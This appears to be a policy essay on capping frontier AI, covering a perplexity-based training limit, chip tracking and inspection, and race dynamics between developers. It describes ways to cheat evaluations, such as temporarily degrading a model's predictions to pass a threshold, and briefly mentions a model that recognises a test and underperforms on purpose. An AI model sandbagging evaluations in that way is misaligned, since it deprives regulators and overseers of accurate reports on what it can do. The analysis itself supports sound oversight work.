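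The scores OpenAI published were measured on its internal codebase, so they show how well each model predicts computer code. The table converts them to perplexities and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token. The conversion assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
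| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences compound from token to token. An improvement of 0.08 per token, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about 3,000 (e⁸) times more probable. The small range is still a problem for a regulator, because a measurement error of 0.04 would be half the difference between those two models.

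### Pachocki's case for the measure

Pachocki argues that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later stages draw out what is already there. OpenAI has tracked progress in pretraining for years with measures like perplexity, which stay useful longer than ordinary tests. The tests that challenged GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by the time of GPT-4, because models had nearly reached the maximum score. Perplexity also does not require developers to guess which abilities to test. Nobody knew in advance that a log-perplexity of about 0.76 would bring major results in mathematics, and OpenAI does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit just above that range would keep developers from reaching abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for.

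A perplexity limit has two further advantages over a fixed compute threshold. It automatically accounts for algorithmic progress in pretraining. Developers also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. This partly solves the problem that nobody can test a model until its developer has built it.

Pachocki's main reason for urgency is that AI may soon improve pretraining. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances could conceivably begin as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He attributes the steep rise in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to earlier investments in research and computing, and less to automation. Even so, AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

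### What the score misses

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The first is that companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a file of 1,000 bytes, with a total log-loss of 250. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. The second looks much worse, although the predictions are equally good.

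The known remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes instead. Both models then score 250 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.36 bits per byte. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested this unit. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. The result of 0.819 was directly comparable because the two companies split text the same way, and it put the model close to the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting every company to use a common test therefore depends more on cooperation than on mathematics.

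The second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A low score also does not prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's first principle concerns intelligence relative to people, but there is no human score to compare with a model's. People do not practise predicting the next fragment of code, and a person's result would show little about their intelligence. A perplexity limit can therefore distinguish one model from another, but it cannot show how far either is ahead of humans.

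The third objection is probably the most damaging. Reasoning in a chain of thought makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, had similar perplexity scores, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit between those two levels would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Pachocki could reply that the abilities of GPT-5.2 were already latent in models like GPT-4. But then a safe limit needs a margin for every later method of drawing out latent abilities, and nobody can estimate how large that margin should be.

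The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the log-perplexity can never reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, for example, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, though it would look smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Thresholds at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

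Because of these weaknesses, perplexity can't be the only measure, and OpenAI doesn't want to use it that way. Alongside other measures, it could reveal a powerful new base model before anyone knew what the model could do, while tests of particular abilities covered gains from reasoning. Thezvi reaches a similar view and wants every frontier company to publish its scores, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company.

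The proposal needs much more than a measure, however, because it sets no first limit and no date. Pachocki says developers might first have to achieve, for example, a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, but Reuters found that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

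Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about who would do the checking. It called for an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It also raised the possibility of a cap on how much frontier AI could improve each year. Combining these ideas with the newer ones could produce a complete rule. For example, no developer could train a model below 0.70 on a common test until an outside inspector had confirmed that its monitors caught nearly all deliberately planted misconduct. The numbers would be debatable, but companies would know what they had agreed to.

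### When a test becomes a target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. AI companies have long had a reason to aim for high scores on public tests. In 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* compared the results to "teaching to the test" and observed that private tests often showed less progress than public ones. Its claim that AI was reaching a plateau has since proved wrong, but the observation about tests does not depend on it.

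Perplexity has remained unusually reliable under this kind of pressure. Many research teams have worked hard to lower it, and Pachocki finds that lower scores still bring more general intelligence. But a legal limit would reverse the incentive, because companies near it would want their models to look worse than they are. Years of attempts to improve the score don't show that it would remain reliable if companies tried to worsen it.

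A company could easily cheat. Suppose its model has a true log-perplexity of 0.69 and the minimum allowed is 0.70. Before the test, the company could add a small step that takes 6% of the probability from the model's predictions and spreads it over all possible tokens. The correct token would usually keep 94% of its probability, which raises the log-perplexity by about −ln 0.94, or 0.06. The model would then score about 0.75 and pass. After the test, the company could delete the step and restore the original model. An inspector would catch this particular trick by examining the weights and the code, but not from the score alone.

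Other methods would let a company build a more capable machine while keeping to the rule, without any deception. It could leave most computer code out of the training data, which would make the model worse at predicting OpenAI's codebase but not necessarily worse at biology. It could also stop pretraining just above the limit and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

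Tests of particular abilities have a similar weakness. A developer can train a model to do badly on questions that resemble the examiner's, and a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. Selling the model partly counteracts this, because a company can hardly advertise its model's skill in biology while telling a regulator that it knows little biology. Customers would also notice what the model could do. These checks disappear if the company keeps its best model for its own use. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

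Regulators can make it harder to cheat on capability tests by keeping the test data secret, replacing it often and using several measures that are difficult to distort at the same time. They can also pay specialists to get the best possible performance out of a model, instead of accepting its first attempt. All these precautions require access to the real model and some assurance that the company does not have a more capable one elsewhere.

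## Checking that companies and states keep to a limit

To find out whether a company has a better model than the one it submits for testing, inspectors have to look for things that are hard to hide, such as chips, buildings, power supplies and staff. How well this works depends mainly on how many chips the forbidden activity needs.

### Why training is easier to check than inference

A frontier training run uses too many chips to hide easily, but the finished model can run on a few chips in an ordinary office. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The main sign of such a site is its cooling equipment.

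Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach that threshold, which makes them nearly useless for forbidden training. But together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of a leading open model, so they are adequate for forbidden inference.

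A limit on training also spares inspectors from having to track copies of a model's weights. Developers train a frontier model on many machines that hold many copies of its weights, and they save many intermediate versions. Barnett adds that someone could extract weights even from secure hardware through side channels (physical signs, such as power use, that reveal what a chip is doing), and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

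Large-scale inference is easier to check. Serving a model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, as training does, so inspectors could enforce a ban on mass release in much the same way as a ban on training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers both, but only for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

### Counting chips as companies make and sell them

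Very few companies can make AI chips, so inspectors have few places to watch. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces nearly all the leading ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation.

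Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work however low the compute threshold falls, because inspectors would register every chip, whether it went to a large site or a small one. They also think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could order the few known plants to stop production if tracking failed. These judgements concern technical feasibility and leave out legal and commercial resistance.

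China has a small, separate supply chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough memory. An agreement that left Huawei out would miss only a small share of world production, but that is still much more than one training run needs. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. At half speed, it could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

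US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, provide the best evidence of what goes wrong after chips leave the factory. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power.

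Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it took indictments and press investigations describing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s that went missing or left legal supply chains, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells. The median results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. However, the share of smuggling that goes undetected is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators learn of between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

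Trade records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to US senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. Nvidia is investigating one customer, the Singapore-based data centre operator Megaspeed, which it stopped supplying after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported 136,000 or more Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's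 sites.

Random checks would easily expose a gap that large. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes asking customers to return particular chips at short notice. If 37% of a customer's chips were missing, as these figures would imply, ten random requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.63¹⁰). If only 1% were missing, a 95% chance would require about 300 requests. The method is therefore good at detecting bulk diversion but much worse at detecting the loss of a few chips at a time. It also doesn't show where the missing chips went.

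This evidence counts heavily against any limit that relies on sales paperwork. Even one per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate, or 6,600 chips, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four days. The evidence counts less against a limit that both the American and Chinese governments want to keep. American investigators can expect little help inside China now because selling the banned chips is legal there. An agreement that bound both countries would give Chinese police a reason to look for unregistered chips, though they might not look hard.

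The United States may soon require better tracking of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department introduce location checks for them and make manufacturers report signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia has also promised tracking software, but Scher and colleagues point out that chip owners could decline to install updates. Barnett therefore wants new chips to work only while they can prove their location.

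### Gathering chips in monitored data centres

Tracking new chips does not cover the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with tax records and search warrants should find more.

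Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Old chips would therefore still matter even though, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter doubles about every nine months. This seems right for a ban on training above a fixed amount of computation, because ten thousand unmonitored H100s will be able to do as much in 2030 as they can now.

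Once the authorities have found the chips, they can require owners to move them into a limited number of declared data centres. Inspectors can then count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras, and if monitoring fails, the operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think declared sites can be controlled now. If the authorities can also track new chips, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

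They expect that search to fail first as thresholds are lowered. A data centre with just under 10,000 H100s might escape detection by satellite, and at half speed it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a ban at that level. They would work better for a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, because the same site would need about eight months to reach it, which leaves time for somebody to notice its electricity use, building permits or staff.

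A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. Eight clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to avoid monitoring under Scher and colleagues' proposal, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The chips would cost around $4 million. This estimate optimistically assumes that linking the clusters wastes no computing power, though researchers continue to reduce the waste. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that linked clusters exchange. Lowering the permitted size would subject many more people to inspection, and a competent cheat might disguise the traffic.

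Inspecting military sites is a political problem as much as a technical one. A state with no forbidden project may still refuse to let rivals into a base that holds AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests keeping AI data centres away from other secret equipment. It also calls for research on data centres built into containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. Barnett cites a hopeful precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about missiles by counting them, which isn't true of chips because a count doesn't show what they are computing.

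### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. An inspector with full access to the code and data could usually tell which, but would also see trade secrets, private messages and perhaps military plans. Most proposals therefore try to let a computer check the work and tell the inspectors only whether it broke a rule. The scheme that Harack and colleagues describe has roughly four steps:

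1. Devices on the data centre's network compute a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from all the data that passes through. The code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later changed the data could not make it match the code.
2. The company declares what its chips did and keeps the underlying data.
3. The company later supplies the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and test whether the work obeyed the rules.
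4. Only the result leaves the neutral site.

The same method could help with limits on capability, since an examiner could confirm that a company's chips run the same model the company submitted for testing.

Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce such codes. Adding new features to chips would take several years, and rivals might not trust them, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network can be much simpler, so both sides can examine them. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, but say the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves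 a cluster. This method supplies only raw evidence, and other tools would have to check whether the declared computation was correct and permitted.

Inspectors could also measure a site's electricity use, estimate how much computation it allows, and compare that estimate with the work the company declared. The accuracy they need depends on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of those, the missing 1% would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough in principle for a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. The same error would hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

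Baker and colleagues examined features inside chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters, and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around all of these methods until researchers make substantial progress. For now, a state that wanted strong assurance of compliance would have to rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, or on switching the chips off.

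### The Oxford study

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard for themselves by adopting four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter as well as large ones.
- Algorithmic progress may be rapid.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to govern even those secret uses in detail.

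They reached three main conclusions. States could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, and a few years of serious effort could probably extend this to rules on what data centres compute. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, above all weapons, face severe technical and political obstacles. Research and policy measures taken now could make later verification cheaper and less threatening to national security. Their ratings for particular agreements vary widely:

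| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

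The "no" for data centres in the middle column matters most because it applies to nearly every limit on training. It is strong evidence that states could not sign such a limit this month and be confident in it by next year, but much weaker evidence that limits are infeasible, because nobody has yet tried to build the missing equipment on a large scale.

The forecast for five years ahead is less certain than the table suggests. The four-step scheme checks only data centres that states have declared. To find undeclared ones, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and similar means. These are worst at finding small sites, which their first assumption makes important. They also assume that governments will have the political will to try, without which they expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable.

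### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits do not provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding type of audit, which includes destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

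Resident inspectors can monitor a site between visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse. No government has invoked this clause in almost three decades, so the convention is better evidence that states will sign such a clause than that they will use it. An agreement can also treat obstruction itself as a violation, much as Nvidia did when it stopped supplying Megaspeed. Enforcers then don't have to prove what a blocked inspection would have found.

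Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal sites that inspectors didn't know about. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

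A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people work on it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 92% with 500 people and just under 10% with 20. In reality the chances are linked, because a state that chooses its staff carefully or threatens their families lowers all of them together.

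Governments can make whistleblowing more likely by offering money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An international agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These measures expose few secrets because they don't require access to anyone's weights or code, but rewards may attract false reports that take time to investigate.

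### Checking restrictions on research

A limit on training computation weakens as algorithms improve, so some proposals would also ban research that makes AI more capable. Such a ban would be harder to check, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might do so, but does not settle what the ban should cover.

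Few people can do this research, which currently helps inspectors. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough that authorities could interview many of them and would notice if a group of leading researchers disappeared from public life. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

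Researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas work, though this helps enforcement less than it first appears. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two 2024 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the ban proposed in 2025 would leave such clusters unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important ideas show their full value only at scale. A secret group could therefore keep coming up with ideas but would struggle to learn which ones mattered.

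Scher lists 28 measures that might help and considers a few especially useful. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find secret projects. At known AI companies, software could screen code for forbidden experiments and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also review every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still invent a better method, but this review would stop the group from using it on the largest clusters, where it would be most useful.

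AI that can do the research itself would remove much of this advantage. A secret project would no longer need to recruit scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it. It could copy its AI researchers and would need only chips, some of which might sit in an undiscovered data centre. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Automation would help inspectors in one way, because reading everything an AI writes during research raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a human researcher writes. But this applies only to AI that runs on monitored chips, so automation probably helps cheats more than inspectors.

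Governments could also use research restrictions to suppress legitimate research and political opponents, since enforcement would involve monitoring scientists' computers, interviewing them about their work and reviewing papers before publication. Counting chips mostly avoids this danger. Scher acknowledges it and is unsure how easily countries could verify such a ban.

### How much assurance each limit needs

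No inspection system catches every violation, so its adequacy depends on how much harm one missed violation would do and how long inspectors have to find it. Suppose they have a 40% chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. If the project takes three years, they have a 78% chance of finding it before it finishes. If it takes six months, the chance is only 23%. A limit that forces violators to work slowly can therefore be enforced with a lower annual chance of detection.

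Reporting duties like those in the EU and California need the least assurance, because a regulator can later correct an omission from a risk report and fine the company. Occasional audits, company records and whistleblower protections are probably enough, and all are available now.

A limit on only the very largest training runs needs more checking, because a rival who cheated could gain a lead of several months. Such runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for a long time, so satellites, chip sales records and resident inspectors would probably expose most of them, if the states involved admitted inspectors to their declared sites. Some uncertainty would be tolerable, since one hidden run slightly above the limit would not usually be a catastrophe.

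A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to account for nearly every group of a hundred or more chips, including military ones, and detect small errors in what large sites declared. Governments cannot do this today. Whether they could in a few years depends mostly on how many chips they lose track of in the meantime.

Research restrictions can work despite many small violations, as long as secret groups make progress slowly enough. Fewer violations would be tolerable if one hidden computing cluster could do the work of a whole laboratory.

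Limits on using a dangerous model that already exists require near certainty that everyone is complying. Inspectors who found 99 of 100 copies would achieve very little if the last one was on a portable disk and its owner had 16 chips to run it on.

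## Economic and military pressure against restraint

Inspectors can enforce a limit only after companies or governments have adopted it. The third premise is that they never will, because any that hold back will lose to competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Philstar (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same point in June 2026, when it asked for the world to have the option of pausing frontier AI.

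This would make limits infeasible only if no agreement, law or penalty could change what each side stands to gain.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

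Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while skills differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team wins.

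In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ.
2. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e ÷ μ.
3. The team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous. This costs it ε ÷ n.
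4. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ ÷ (e × n). If μ is at least e × n, they take full precautions.

No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives the results of their formulas when μ is 2.

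| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do more teams. (If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then less likely to win.)

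Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it takes risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, while one far ahead can take full precautions. But more openness can also lower the risk. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

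This bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared standards outweighed this. In the model, revealing a close race could make every team less careful. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. The model also covers only knowledge of how capable rivals are and leaves out knowledge of how careful they are, which an inspector would supply.

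The model leaves out much else. It has one race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and share a market. Precautions in the model only cause delay, but in practice customers will pay for a system that does what they asked. The teams also cannot decline to race. Even so, competition in the model does not always make teams cut precautions, because they take full precautions without any agreement when skill matters enough.

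### Two companies and their payoffs

A simpler example lets companies choose whether to race. If two companies both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance, as one company sees it, that its rival will hold back:

Holding back is worth 4p.

Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2.

Holding back is better when 4p is more than p + 2, or when p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could run off after a hare. Both companies want the same outcome, and each fears only that the other will not trust it enough to hold back. Trustworthy information can then be enough to make them hold back without being forced. If a company thinks its rival is as likely to race as not, holding back is worth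 2 and racing 2.5. If an embedded evaluator's report raises p to 90%, holding back is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9.

Now suppose that racing alone brings 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever p is. This is the true prisoner's dilemma. Even if the company were certain that its rival had stopped, it would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

Penalties can encourage restraint. The expected penalty for breaking an agreement, F, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Holding back is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival complies, is above 2 − F. For example, if inspectors impose a penalty of 3 on half of all violators, F is 1.5, and holding back is better if the rival is more likely than not to comply. If F is above 2, holding back is always better.

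Rivals can also punish each other by going back to racing. Suppose the companies face the choice repeatedly, and a single breach ends their cooperation for good. A company that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of a further round is above one third. This threat fails if winning one round decides everything, which many people fear could happen with recursive self-improvement.

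The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the players think the race is. If a company that races alone gets 5 when all goes well but 0 in a disaster, racing alone is worth less than the 4 it would get if both companies held back once the chance of disaster passes 20%. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, but at a 25% chance of disaster, the company would still need to be about 89% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Two people can agree about all the commercial facts and still disagree about which game the companies are playing, because one of them fears the technology more.

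### What a lead is worth to a company

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial stock offering on record. The base offering raised about $81 billion, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two months earlier, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, about as much as the United States produces in a year. Karpf believes that Amodei's fears about AI are genuine but come second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

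That criticism is only partly fair. A company that sells shares can still train more slowly, and one with $81 billion in new money can afford to wait longer than one that is running out. But the company now also answers to shareholders who invested expecting rapid growth.

Its rivals are under similar pressure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, calls being at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would also hurt many people outside AI companies.

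Investors want returns as well as speed, though. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day in autumn 2026 because shareholders feared its spending plans. An agreement that made every company's training runs smaller would slow progress but also cut costs, so some shareholders might welcome it.

Google's experience is also the best evidence that a company that falls behind can recover. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote off Gemini and no longer counted DeepMind among the frontier companies, according to Xataka. By the end of November Google had released four new Gemini models and was competing at the top again. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kavukcuoglu says early users were ready to change platforms when they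 found something that worked better. When customers switch this easily, a lead is valuable, but a company that has lost it can also win them back.

This may change if AI comes to do most of the research. Fortune (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's agents were already producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If better models speed up the search for still better ones, a company that stops for a month loses more than a month's progress.

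### Anthropic's broken promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

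This is a clear but slightly odd case of competition defeating a limit. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face an unbearable choice, although, according to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

The promise was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. Any company that writes, measures and enforces its own limit will face the same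 temptation.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It moved stronger protection against the theft of model weights by hostile states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also made two conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team:

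- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions, and delay until it can.

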